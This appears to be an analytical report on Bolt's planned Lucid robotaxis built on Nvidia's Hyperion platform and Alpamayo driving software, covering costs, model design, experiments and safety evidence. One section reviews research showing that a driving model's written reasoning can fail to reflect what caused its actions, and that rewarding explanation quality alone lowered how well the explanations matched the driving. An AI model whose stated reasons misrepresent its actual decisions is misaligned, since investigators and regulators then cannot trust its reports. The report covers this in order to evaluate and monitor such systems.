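TechInsights' *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026) rated Halos becoming software that can go into production cars as more important than the new partners Nvidia announced alongside it. This seems right for Bolt, because a supervisor that Nvidia maintains would save Lucid, which has little money to spare, from writing its own.

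### Is a shared platform a good choice?

The main argument for Hyperion is cost. If choosing and qualifying a set of sensors and computers cost €100 million (an invented figure), that would be €4,000 for each of Bolt's 25,000 cars. If ten fleets of that size shared the work, it would be €400 per car. Counterpoint Research also expects the validated computer, software and sensors to save carmakers considerable time. Nvidia includes guidance on where to mount the sensors.

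A common design would also help Bolt because it plans to use the same driving software in cars from several manufacturers, starting with Lucid. If those cars have similar sensors, data from a Lucid in Madrid should also help develop the software for a van from another brand, although some of the work will need repeating because the van's cameras will sit higher.

Some of the companies listed as using Hyperion use only part of it. Isuzu's autonomous bus project with the Japanese company TIER IV (2026), which leads development of the open-source driving software Autoware, uses the Thor chip, and Nvidia counts this as partial adoption of Hyperion. In January, Lucid likewise described the Thor-based computer in the Gravity robotaxi as part of the platform. Two vehicles "on Hyperion" may therefore share a chip but have quite different sensors, which would eliminate much of the saving on qualification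 and data.

Hyperion's other attraction is the choice of driving software. Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division presented its self-driving ID. Buzz van, which uses Hyperion, as a base for different driving systems. If the Alpamayo Stack performed poorly, Bolt could in principle keep its cars and install another company's driving software, but the new software would need adapting to the Lucid's sensors, and Bolt would have to repeat much of the testing and approval. Replacing the software would still be cheaper than replacing 25,000 cars.

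Dependence on Nvidia is the most serious objection, and Bolt's October decision made it stronger. Nvidia is now due to supply the chip and the driving software, and probably the supervising software too. If its engineers write both programs, they may make the same mistaken assumption in both. Bolt also has little protection against price increases or late delivery unless a contract provides it. In its press releases, Nvidia offers many features only on a "when-and-if-available basis" and disclaims liability for delays. This is standard legal language, and Nvidia could promise much more in a supply contract, but neither Lucid nor Bolt has published one.

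A shared platform can also spread a fault across many fleets. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in DriveOS in another company's robotaxi, regulators might reasonably stop Bolt's cars as well, even if none of them had malfunctioned. The same applies to a security hole in the computers. However, with more cars on the platform, someone is likely to find a flaw sooner, and one repair can fix it everywhere. Bolt could reduce the risk by sending each update to a hundred cars first and waiting a few days before updating the rest.

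Lucid also has to provide a second brake unit, the cooling, the wiring and the connection between the Thors and its own steering controllers. Nvidia says on its product page that the hardware stays the same from Level 2 to Level 4 and that software updates unlock the higher levels, but this can be true only of the parts Nvidia specifies, since no update can add a brake unit. Lucid is better prepared for this work than most carmakers because its Gravity already uses a DRIVE AGX computer and DriveOS, as Nvidia noted when it showed the car at a Munich motor show.

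On balance, a shared platform looks like the right choice for these two companies. Lucid could hardly afford to develop its own computers and sensors, and buying a complete system from a robotaxi developer would only make the companies dependent on a different supplier. However, the claimed savings are still mostly forecasts by Nvidia and analysts. Potter noted that none of the European projects Nvidia presented in October was yet running as a full commercial service. Uber may provide an earlier test, since it plans to start a fleet using Nvidia's hardware and driving software in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027. The Decoder, a technology news site, doubted that this timetable would hold.

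### What Bolt's cars will carry

Lucid and Bolt have not said which generation of Hyperion they will use, or how closely they will follow it. Hyperion 10 is the obvious candidate today, but Nvidia could replace it before Lucid builds its first self-driving Midsize cars, in 2028 at the earliest. The best evidence of what the hardware will be is Lucid's 2025 plan to use two Thor computers running DriveOS in its private midsize cars. A taxi version would probably have at least as much computing power. It might also have more lidars, because a taxi pulls in and out of traffic all day and needs a good view to the side.

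The companies also have not published the sensor positions, who makes the control unit or how much electricity the equipment uses. Most of this can wait until Lucid is closer to production, but the sensor positions are more urgent because the recordings Bolt plans to make in Madrid in 2027 should match the view from the final car.

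## The driving software: Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack

On 21 October Bolt chose the Alpamayo Stack, Nvidia's complete driving software, which filled the main gap in the September plan. Bolt and Nvidia will tune it together for European roads.

The choice was not very surprising, since both companies already had ties to Nvidia. Bolt and Nvidia were working on a platform for self-driving cars in Europe that combined data from Bolt's ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets with Nvidia's tools. Autonomous Vehicle International listed the Alpamayo models among those tools. Nvidia's *Redefining Auto Innovation With AI and Digitalization* names Lucid among the companies that adopted DRIVE AV, an earlier name in Nvidia's driving software, for Level 4 cars.

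In the US, Lucid's Gravity robotaxis for Uber use Nuro's software instead, so Lucid now has two robotaxi customers on two different driving systems, as Lambert pointed out. Nvidia's hardware can also run Nuro's software, according to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA advances frontier of level 4 autonomous driving*, so the split isn't a hardware requirement. Supporting both systems means more work for Lucid, which has to test separately how each one's commands reach the steering and brakes, but it also gives Lucid some protection if one falls behind. Nuro is further along in Lucid's cars, since it is already testing on public roads.

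Bolt probably chose Nvidia because it wants to put one driving system into several manufacturers' cars, and Nvidia already works with many of them. Bolt does not appear to be relying on Nvidia exclusively, as its test programme in Luxembourg uses technology from Pony.ai.

### What the stack contains

Lambert reported that Nvidia describes the Alpamayo Stack as "reasoning AI" combined with classical perception and planning. These are two ways of solving the same problem. An example that shows the difference is a delivery van stopped in the taxi's lane on a narrow two-way street, with a scooter coming the other way.

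A classical system divides the job among separate programs. One finds the van, the scooter and the kerb and gives each a position, size and speed. Another predicts where the scooter will be over the next few seconds. A planner then compares possible paths using rules and penalties that engineers have written, such as a minimum gap to a scooter. If the taxi does something wrong, engineers can check each program's output to find the one that failed. However, someone has to anticipate each situation. If the van has its hazard lights on and its loading ramp down, a human driver can tell that it will be there for ten minutes. If the perception program passes on only a stationary box, the planner may wait behind it.

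A learned model can use a single neural network, trained on recordings of people driving, to turn video into a path for the car. It can learn what a lowered ramp means without anyone writing a rule about ramps. But engineers cannot easily trace its mistakes to their causes, and it may produce a bad path in scenes unlike its training data.

A car that has both a learned model and a classical system needs a way to settle disagreements between them. In one common arrangement, the learned model proposes a path and the classical system checks it against measured distances. If the path around the van would pass 40 cm from the scooter, the classical system rejects it and the taxi waits. Alternatively, both systems can propose paths and a third program can score them. Engineers can also keep the classical planner in reserve to stop the car when the learned model produces nothing usable. Nvidia's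 description includes classical planning as well as perception, which suggests that this half of the stack can produce its own path as well as reject bad ones. Halos OS adds separate emergency functions underneath.

The logic that chooses between the two will probably determine much of how the taxi behaves. If the check is too strict, the taxi sits behind the van and blocks the street, while a check that is too lenient adds little protection. In a Level 2 car, the human driver settles such cases by taking the wheel, but a robotaxi has to settle them in software. Bolt should therefore want to know how often the two halves disagree on European streets and how the car responds.

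The Alpamayo Stack's relationship to DRIVE AV is less clear. Around June 2026, Nvidia still called the driving software on Hyperion DRIVE AV, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Drive Hyperion expands to more robotaxi fleets*. The Alpamayo Stack now has the same role, so it is probably a successor to DRIVE AV or a new name for a later version of it.

The October description includes classical modules, but in June 2025 Wu wrote in *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out* that DRIVE AV went from sensor data to control of the car without predefined rules or traditional modules. Nvidia may have changed the design, or Wu may have exaggerated how little of the classical approach was left. Exaggeration seems quite likely, because Wu also wrote that customers could adopt only part of the software, which would be difficult if it were all one network. For a car without a driver,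 a design with an independent classical half is more reassuring than one without it.

### From video to a path

The Alpamayo models are Nvidia's openly released driving models, distinct from the complete stack. Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains the approach. The model it describes, also called Alpamayo-R1, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and produces both text and a movement. The version in Bolt's cars will surely differ, but the basic steps are probably similar.

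The model takes in two seconds of video and a record of the car's recent motion. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. Seven cameras were available, but these experiments used only two forward-facing ones, a wide-angle and a telephoto, and no radar or lidar. If Bolt's version is similar, the classical half of the stack will have to supply most of the information about what is beside and behind the car.

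A language model called Cosmos-Reason then processes the image tokens and any navigation instruction, and writes a short explanation, called the reasoning trace, of what the car should do and why. For the delivery van, the trace might be "Nudge left to pass the stopped van, because the oncoming lane is clear."

A smaller network, the action expert, turns all of this into a path. It receives the main model's internal results for the video, the motion and the reasoning trace. It begins with random numbers and corrects them in a few steps until they form a plausible manoeuvre, a technique called flow matching. Each step follows the rule

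new controls = old controls + step size × predicted correction,

where the network calculates the correction from the current controls, the scene and the reasoning trace. With a step size of 0.2, it takes five steps from noise to a finished manoeuvre.

The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. Equations of motion convert the pairs into positions. If the car is travelling at 13.9 metres a second and the first acceleration is −2 metres per second squared, then a tenth of a second later it has moved 1.38 metres and slowed to 13.7 metres a second. The process then starts again with newer video.

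Expressing the path this way should suit Bolt's plan to use several makes of car, because the model only has to output the bend and each vehicle's controller can work out the steering angle. For example, to follow a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car with 2.9 metres between its axles has to turn its front wheels by about 8 degrees, and a van with 3.3 metres by about 9.

### Teaching the model to give reasons

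Nvidia trained and evaluated the model on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Recordings of human driving show what a driver did but not why, so Nvidia also built the Chain of Causation dataset, which contains 700,000 video segments with written explanations.

The researchers set strict rules for these explanations because earlier datasets contained many vague ones, such as advice to be cautious. Each label must name a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and only the causes that led to it. Those causes must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. Otherwise, an annotator who had seen the whole clip might attribute braking to a child who had not yet appeared, and the model would learn to give causes that were not yet visible. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and the researchers wanted people to write or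 verify about a tenth.

After the model had learned to imitate these examples, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for the same scene, each with an explanation and a path, and training increased the likelihood of answers that scored above the group's average. The score combined a larger AI model's grade for the explanation, a simple rule-based check of whether the explanation matched the path, and a penalty for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the path a human had driven.

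### What the experiments found

To test whether the explanations helped, the researchers compared Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline they trained on the same driving segments to produce only paths. In open-loop tests, the model predicted a path for a recorded drive, and its prediction did not change the recording. In closed-loop tests, the model steered a simulated car, so one mistake could lead to another.

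| Test | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Open loop: path error, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Closed loop: scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Closed loop: scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Closed loop: distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

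In the open-loop rows, the model predicts six paths, and the error is the average distance over six seconds between the closest prediction and the path the human driver took. Reasoning reduced that error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in difficult ones. One would expect a larger gain in difficult scenes if the explanations help in situations that need thought. But best-of-six scoring is generous, since a car can follow only one path. For the path the model rated most likely, the average error was almost two metres even after the full reinforcement training.

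The closed-loop test covered 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, and reasoning mostly helped the car stay on the road. The fall from 17% to 11% is a real improvement, equal to about five fewer cases of leaving the road. The fall in close encounters is less than one scene and well within the margin of error, so the "25% reduction" in the paper's summary means very little. Reasoning also barely changed the distance between close encounters for which the car was at fault, which went from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

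These results fall far short of showing that the software is safe enough for Level 4. The closed-loop test covered at most 25 minutes of driving in total. The simulated pedestrians and other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did, so a driver behind would not brake if the test car slowed down unexpectedly. This can make the model look worse than it is, but the lack of unpredictable reactions can also make it look better. The figure of half a kilometre between events is not a forecast for passengers, because the researchers picked these scenes for their difficulty.

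In a test with a small model and a fixed amount of training, increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced the error by about 13%, but increasing it further to 2 million reduced the error by less than 1% more. A larger model or longer training might make better use of the extra data. Still, the result suggests that Bolt's recordings from Madrid will be valuable mainly where they contain things that Nvidia's existing data lacks.

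### Making it fast enough for a car

Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, just under the 100 milliseconds the researchers give as a typical limit. Writing the explanation took 70 of those milliseconds, and a version that produced only the path took 29 in total. Generating the path one token at a time, instead of with flow matching, raised the full model's total to 312 milliseconds.

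However, the researchers measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, not on the Thor computer in a Hyperion car. A car's computer has less power and cooling and also has to run other programs, so the same model would probably be slower there.

Nvidia separates its large models from the smaller ones that drive the car. In January, Nvidia (2026) released Alpamayo 1, which has 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It described the Alpamayo models as teachers that would not normally run in the vehicle. Developers train a smaller model to imitate a teacher's answers, a process called distillation. Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia (2026) announced in March, is the same size. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, and Nvidia argues that distilling from it will give carmakers' smaller models better reasoning and perception.

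Alpamayo 2 Edge, announced on the same day as Bolt's choice, is meant to run in the car. Briski (2026) described it in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* as a compact reasoning model for Thor that interprets the scene and plans the car's motion in real time. It has 2 billion parameters, according to 凤凰网, and Nvidia designed it to run ten times a second (10 Hz).

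At 50 km/h the car travels about 1.4 metres between updates, but it can take longer than one update to react. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb just after the model receives a set of images, the pedestrian will first appear in the next set, up to 0.1 seconds later. The model may then need another 0.1 seconds to produce a new path. By then the car has travelled 2.8 metres, and braking hard at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres. A human driver who needs a full second to react would travel 14 metres before braking.

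10 Hz is fast enough if the model reaches it while the car's other software is running. The greater risk is that a small model interprets the scene incorrectly. In the Alpamayo-R1 experiments, a version with 7 billion parameters had 11% less path error than one with 0.5 billion. Distillation should recover some of the accuracy a small model loses, but probably not all.

Bolt's cars may not use Alpamayo 2 Edge. They are not due before 2028, and Nvidia went through three generations of teacher model in 2026 alone, so a later model of similar size seems more likely.

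### Do the explanations match the driving?

In January, Nvidia made two claims about written reasoning, either of which could be true without the other. It said that reasoning would improve driving in rare situations, and that it would make the car's decisions explainable, which Nvidia called critical to trust and safety.

Alpamayo-R1's results give the first claim some support, since the path-only baseline did worse, but they do not show that the car has to write explanations while it drives. The benefit might come from the training, which forces the model to learn what matters in a scene. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that a faster model may keep the performance gains from reasoning data while its explanations no longer reflect what caused its actions. In that case, Nvidia could run the model in the car without generating the text and recover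 most of the computing time.

The second claim matters more to a regulator or an accident investigator. Suppose a taxi brakes sharply, the car behind hits it, and the log contains the sentence "Slowing for a pedestrian at the crossing." The investigator needs to know whether the pedestrian caused the braking. Alpamayo-R1's action expert has access to the images as well as the text, so it could have braked because of something else in the images, such as a shadow. The logged sentence would then be a plausible but incorrect explanation.

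*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested for this by giving models contradictory explanations for the same scene, some calling for emergency braking and others for a turn or hard acceleration. The paths hardly changed as long as the model could use the images or the car's recent motion. Removing the explanation also made little difference. For Alpamayo 1.5, the paper found no measurable influence of the text on the path in any of its set-ups, and it called such explanations "functionally decorative".

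*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports the opposite conclusion about the same model, based on another set of tests called VLADriveBench. When researchers altered the explanations in these tests too, they found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, has no effect.

The test conditions may explain part of this conflict. VLADriveBench used CARLA, a driving simulator whose computer-drawn streets look unlike the real video Alpamayo learned from. The images may have been less useful to the model there, giving the text more influence. *CausalDriveBench* found that pattern in a different model, OpenREAD, whose text had a small effect once the researchers removed the images, but not in Alpamayo 1.5, so this explanation is a guess. For now, it is reasonable not to treat the model's stated reason as evidence of what caused a manoeuvre.

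Nvidia's own experiments give another reason for caution, because they show that Alpamayo-R1's explanations can improve while describing its driving less accurately. Before reinforcement learning, the explanations matched the model's paths 62% of the time under the researchers' simple rules. When the researchers rewarded only good explanations, the grade for the explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match with the path fell to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that figure to 85%, and it was 83% after they also added a reward for safety.

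Nvidia's new AlpaJudge tool grades the quality of driving explanations and filters out poor labels, 凤凰网 reported. This should improve the training data, but a high grade does not guarantee that the explanation is related to the path.

Even unfaithful explanations could be useful, because a mismatch between the text and the planned path could trigger an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* studies how to check for such mismatches while the car is moving. If the text calls for a stop and the path continues through the junction, something has gone wrong. At 83% agreement, a model that runs ten times a second would set off the alarm 1.7 times a second on average. The true rate in ordinary driving should be much lower, because the researchers measured agreement on moments that involve a decision and counted as a mismatch any text their rules could not interpret. The alarm rate would still have to fall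 a long way before a taxi could act on the alarm. The check also cannot catch cases where the text and the path agree but are both wrong.

Other researchers are working on better tests and training. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object cited in the explanation from the images, then checks how the explanation and path change. For example, if the car still brakes after a pedestrian is removed, the pedestrian was not the reason for braking. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios, rewarding it for both faithful reasoning and an accurate path.

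After a crash, investigators should also test the software with the object removed from the recording. Bolt could keep the sensor recordings, replay them with the pedestrian edited out, and see whether the software brakes again. The written explanations would help engineers search millions of recordings for particular events, such as every case in which the car yielded to a cyclist, though this is a more modest benefit than having a car that can account for its decisions.

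### The record on real roads

The researchers tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car in city traffic and reported that it handled complex situations without human intervention. In their example, the car stops at a red light, waits, and turns when the light changes. They do not give the distance covered, so the test shows that the model can control a car but not how often it would fail.

Mercedes-Benz is the closest example of everyday use. It has worked with Nvidia on MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which assists the driver on point-to-point trips within a city. In October, the carmaker expected German approval for the function soon, 凤凰网 reported. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, called it the company's first system of this kind for the "western world", according to *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026). The two companies have extended their partnership to Level 4 limousines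 with Hyperion and Alpamayo software.

MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system, so the driver corrects its mistakes. It gives Nvidia useful experience, especially on German streets, but is weak evidence that the software can drive a robotaxi. If the system needed one correction every 10,000 km, to use an invented figure, a private owner who drives 15,000 km a year would step in once or twice a year and would probably think it excellent. At the same rate, Bolt's 25,000 taxis, each driving 80,000 km a year, would cover 2 billion km and need 200,000 corrections a year, or about 550 a day, with nobody at the wheel to make them. Many of these cases would end with nothing worse than a taxi stopped in an awkward place, but some would be more serious.

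The first evidence of how the software performs without a driver should come from Uber's planned fleet in California. Nvidia aims to expand from there to a total of 28 markets by 2028. If it keeps to that schedule, Bolt will be able to study a record of driverless operation before Lucid builds its first self-driving Midsize car. How much of that record applies to Madrid will depend on how well the software handles narrower streets, different signs and local driving habits.

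## Adapting the system to European roads and showing it is safe

Nvidia's driving models were trained on recordings from 25 countries, so most of the work left for Europe involves uncommon local situations, such as a tram sharing a lane with cars or a van double-parked in a medieval street. Engineers collect these situations on the road, turn them into training and test material, and repeat the process with each version of the software. They also have to show that the system is safe enough to run without a driver, which is probably harder.

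### The March partnership

In March 2026, seven months before choosing the Alpamayo Stack, Bolt agreed with Nvidia to build a "learning engine" for self-driving cars in Europe. Bolt supplies data from its ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets, and Nvidia supplies AI models, simulation software and computing infrastructure. Engadget's *NVIDIA and Bolt team up for European robotaxis* explained that Bolt gets technology that would be impractical for it to build alone, while Nvidia gains a major customer and access to Bolt's driving data.

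Bolt plans to search its driving data with Cosmos, Nvidia's family of AI models for analysing and generating video of the physical world. It will use Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, to rebuild recorded drives in 3D, and then use Cosmos to generate more data from them.

Nvidia and Uber are building a similar system to find rare scenarios in fleet data, according to Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, so Bolt won't be the only company with these tools. Any advantage for Bolt would have to come from its data, since few companies send as many cars through European city streets every day.

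### What Bolt's fleet can supply

A ride-hailing company's trip records give the time and place of each pick-up and drop-off. The driver's phone can also record the route, the speed and perhaps sudden braking. Bolt could use this data to learn where passengers like to wait and which streets its drivers avoid when schools close. A street where drivers often brake hard would be a good place to send a recording car.

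Trip records can also help Bolt design its safety tests. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Nvidia's guide to producing safety evidence by Topan, Anand and colleagues, states that test driving has to match the driving customers will do. A dataset with too many motorway kilometres cannot support a claim about city junctions. Bolt can count how many of its trips happen at night, at airports or in narrow streets, while a developer without a ride-hailing business would have to guess.

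But trip records contain no pictures, so they can show that a driver slowed down without showing why. A phone that logs its position once a second records 900 points over a 15-minute trip. Over the same trip, the 14 outside cameras of a Hyperion 10 car would take 378,000 pictures at 30 a second each.

It is not clear whether Bolt's data includes camera footage. Rebuilding drives in simulation requires images, so Bolt either has some or expects to collect them. Dashcams would only partly replace a robotaxi's sensors, because a single camera behind the windscreen can't see what is beside the car or measure distances. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia's new Foundation4D tool can label video from several cameras without lidar. This could make cheaply equipped cars more useful, but few ride-hailing drivers have several cameras.

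The software also has to learn from data recorded by the robotaxi's own sensors. The faint radar echo from a bicycle beside a van, for example, depends partly on the bumper in front of the radar, and phones and dashcams don't record radar. Bolt therefore still needs the recordings it plans to make in Madrid.

### Personal data

The partners said their use of fleet data would comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. This is a modest commitment, since the law would apply to them anyway. Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's head of autonomous driving, went further in a statement that appeared in EV Magazine's *Bolt and NVIDIA*, promising a European-led service "while maintaining full control over our data and technology".

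That seems to conflict with Engadget's description, in which Nvidia gets access to the data as part of the deal. Both could be true if Bolt lets Nvidia use the recordings for their joint project but not to train models for other customers. If the contract allows wider use, footage from Bolt's cars could help improve Uber's robotaxis. The companies have not published the terms.

Consent is harder to get for street recordings than for trip records, because a passenger can accept terms in an app but a cyclist has no chance to agree to a camera on a passing car. The GDPR recognises legal grounds other than consent, but a company must still limit what it keeps and for how long, and must meet further conditions to send the data to the US. Topan and colleagues recommend designing any system for customers' recordings around consent, anonymisation and regional rules from the start. Anonymisation usually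 means blurring faces and number plates, which can remove useful information, because a glance over the shoulder is one of the best signs that a cyclist is about to pull out.

### From one cyclist to a new release

Suppose a recording car follows a cyclist down a narrow street where a van is double-parked. The cyclist swings left to pass the van, into the car's path, and the human driver brakes hard. The account below uses Nvidia's tools and the process that Topan and colleagues describe, but Bolt's own process may differ.

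The car saves the data from all its sensors, timed by a common clock so that radar echoes and camera images from the same instant can be matched. The event lasts perhaps eight seconds in thousands of hours of driving. To find similar events, engineers can use Cosmos Dataset Search, which converts each clip into a list of numbers. Clips of similar situations get similar numbers, so a search can find cyclists passing vans even if nobody has labelled them. If it finds only six clips, all in dry weather, the engineers know what the recording cars should record next.

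Labelling software then draws boxes around the cyclist and the van, marks the lanes and notes the weather, and people check its work. A consistent error here affects every later stage. If the software draws every van 30 cm too narrow, the car will learn that gaps are wider than they are, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal the mistake. Topan and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the labels' error rates and allow for them in the safety argument.

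The next tool, Omniverse NuRec, uses the recording to build a three-dimensional model of the street, which it can show from positions the real car never reached. The simulator needs these views because new software may drive the car differently from the recording. If the software brakes a second earlier, for example, the simulator has to produce what the cameras would have seen from further back.

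Engineers can now vary the event. For example, five approach speeds, six moments for the cyclist to swing out and four gap widths would make 120 versions, or 360 in three kinds of weather. A tool called Cosmos Transfer adds effects such as rain and snow, and Nvidia's new Cosmos 3 Nano models can generate lidar data and views from several cameras. All 360 versions come from one street and one van, so engineers can learn a lot about this manoeuvre from them, but not how often it happens.

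The engineers use some of these scenes to retrain the software and keep others for testing, since the software could otherwise pass by memorising the test scenes. They should keep every version of a test street out of retraining, because two versions of the same street are too alike for one to be a fair test of the other.

AlpaSim, Nvidia's openly released simulator, can then run the closed-loop test, in which the new software steers the simulated car and engineers check whether it leaves the cyclist enough room. The engineers also have to repeat the tests of ordinary driving, because software trained on hundreds of swerving cyclists may start braking for every bicycle near a van. They can find that fault by replaying recordings, because the needless brake command is the failure. Replay also takes far fewer resources than closed-loop simulation.

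If the new version passes, it still has to run on the car's real computer, on a test track and on public roads with a supervisor before it reaches the fleet. The fleet then sends back data on further unusual events, and the process repeats.

Nvidia wants to automate much of this. Its Alpamayo Agentic Factory, due in early 2027, uses AI agents to connect data preparation, retraining and simulated testing. Nvidia forecasts that a similar project led by Porsche could eliminate up to 90% of repeated road tests and shorten development by up to 85%, 凤凰网 reported. Even much smaller reductions would help Bolt when it moves to a new city. But faster development also produces more versions of the software, each of which needs evidence that it is safe.

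### Halos SAFE

On 21 October, the day Bolt chose its driving software, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation). It connects four kinds of testing through shared scenarios and performance targets. Potter explained that developers should get evidence that a regulator can trace back to specific tests, rather than just a pass or fail result.

| Kind of test | What is real | What it can show about the cyclist | Main weakness |
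|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The driving software | How the car handles hundreds of versions of the event | The simulated street or cyclist may behave unrealistically |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the car's computer | Whether the computer produces a new path in time | The sensor signals are still artificial |
| Road trials | The whole car, with a supervisor | How the car behaves around real cyclists | Rare events seldom occur |
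| Fleet monitoring | The whole car, in daily service | How often the event happens and how it ends | The public already bears the risk |

Halos SAFE appears to be a new version of the Safety Evaluation Framework that Topan and colleagues describe. Nvidia presented that framework in June as a basis for Level 2 to Level 4 safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable. In October, 钛媒体's *五一视界加入英伟达Halos SAFE生态，推进仿真与安全验证协同* called Halos SAFE "newly upgraded".

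Nvidia developed the evaluation workflows with dSPACE, IVEX and TÜV Rheinland. Reports of the launch do not describe each company's role, but the companies' usual work suggests what they did. The German company dSPACE makes simulators and hardware-in-the-loop equipment, and the Belgian company IVEX makes software that searches driving data for unsafe behaviour. TÜV Rheinland is a German testing and certification organisation, so it probably advised on what an assessor would accept.

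TÜV Rheinland has also assessed the safety planning for Nvidia's Level 4 system on Hyperion 10, including the testing strategy. The assessment used ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (hazards that arise when nothing has broken) and ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles). It does not establish how well the system drives. Because TÜV Rheinland helped to develop the workflows, a regulator might reasonably ask someone else to judge the results.

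Nvidia also has its own inspection lab, which checks how partners have integrated the Halos safety products and issues reports and certificates, according to Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. These documents are meant to support independent certification, so Lucid and Bolt would still need an outside assessor for the complete car.

The obvious worry is that Nvidia supplies both the driving software and many of the tools for testing it. The framework's design partly addresses this, because standard connections link the simulator, the driving software and the scoring program, and a developer can replace any one of them without rebuilding the others. Bolt could run the cyclist scenario in another company's simulator before any regulator asks, and similar results would be much better evidence than a second run in Nvidia's.

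### How far the cars would have to drive

If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* deaths per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3 ÷ r.

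Western European countries have very roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. This is an assumed round figure, but it fits the range that Topan and colleagues give for human drivers, one death per 1 million to 10 million hours depending on the region. At an average of 50 km/h, that range is equal to 2 to 20 deaths per billion kilometres. The distance needed is therefore

n ≈ 3 ÷ (5 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 600 million km.

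The table compares this with two other targets, again assuming that each car drives 80,000 km a year at an average of 20 km/h. Topan and colleagues suggest a target ten times stricter than the human rate, and the junction target is one of their examples for an advanced Level 2 system.

| Target | Failure-free driving needed | Time for 100 test cars | Time for 25,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 deaths per billion km | 600 million km | 75 years | 3.6 months |
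| Ten times fewer | 6 billion km | 750 years | 3 years |
| Fewer than one serious conflict at junctions per 20,000 hours | 60,000 hours, or 1.2 million km | 8 weeks | About 5 hours |

No test fleet can drive far enough before launch to prove the fatality rate. The full fleet could cover the distance in under four months, but only by carrying passengers in cars whose safety is still unproven. If the taxis were only as safe as average human drivers, one would expect three deaths over that distance. A single death would lengthen the test to about 950 million km, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers.

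The comparison is rough because national figures include motorways, country roads and drunk drivers, while Bolt's taxis would mostly drive slowly through cities, where pedestrians and cyclists make up more of the victims. A fairer standard would be the death rate for sober professional drivers on the same streets, but that is much harder to find.

An average can also hide a higher risk for some groups. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a self-driving system is safer than people overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Bolt's fleet could similarly cause fewer deaths in total while making narrow streets more dangerous for cyclists. Bolt would need separate results for cyclists, and splitting the data means collecting even more of it.

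Software updates make the problem worse. If a new version drives differently, the kilometres driven by the old version are only partial evidence that the new one is safe. A company that updates its cars every month may never finish a 600-million-kilometre test of any one version.

### Using simulation to fill the gap

Developers can break the problem into failures that are common enough to measure. For example, one Level 4 target in Topan and colleagues' guide allows a camera error to affect a lane change once per 10,000 hours. If radar and lidar prevented a collision in 999 of every 1,000 such cases, these errors would lead to a collision only once per 10 million hours. Engineers can test the two rates separately, but multiplying them is valid only if the same conditions, such as spray from a lorry, do not cause both failures.

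Simulation makes these tests repeatable. With 60,000 hours of suitable recordings, a developer could test a new version on all of them in 60 hours by running 1,000 simulators at normal speed. Testing only the junctions would be much quicker. Simulation can also include a child running out from behind the van, which would be too dangerous to stage with a real child.

But a billion simulated kilometres are weak evidence of safety if the simulated cyclist is easier to see than a real one. Topan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their remedies is to repeat a real drive in the simulator with the same software and sensor inputs. Suppose the real car began to brake 0.8 seconds after the cyclist swung out, and the simulated car after 0.6. At 50 km/h, the simulated car would start braking almost three metres earlier than the real one. Engineers can measure this gap over many drives,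 then improve the simulator or add a margin to its results.

This check works only for recorded events. If the simulated cyclist swings out half a second later than the real one did, and in the rain, there is no real drive to compare it with. NuRec also has to fill in whatever the original cameras could not see, such as the far side of the van, and it is hard to know how a real cyclist would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

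Engineers can re-enact some of the variations on a test track with a dummy cyclist. They can also check whether the simulator predicts the right rate of common events, such as hard braking. If it does, they can treat that as a reason to trust it on rarer events, though this is still an extrapolation. Checking the simulated death rate directly would take the hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving that the simulator is meant to replace.

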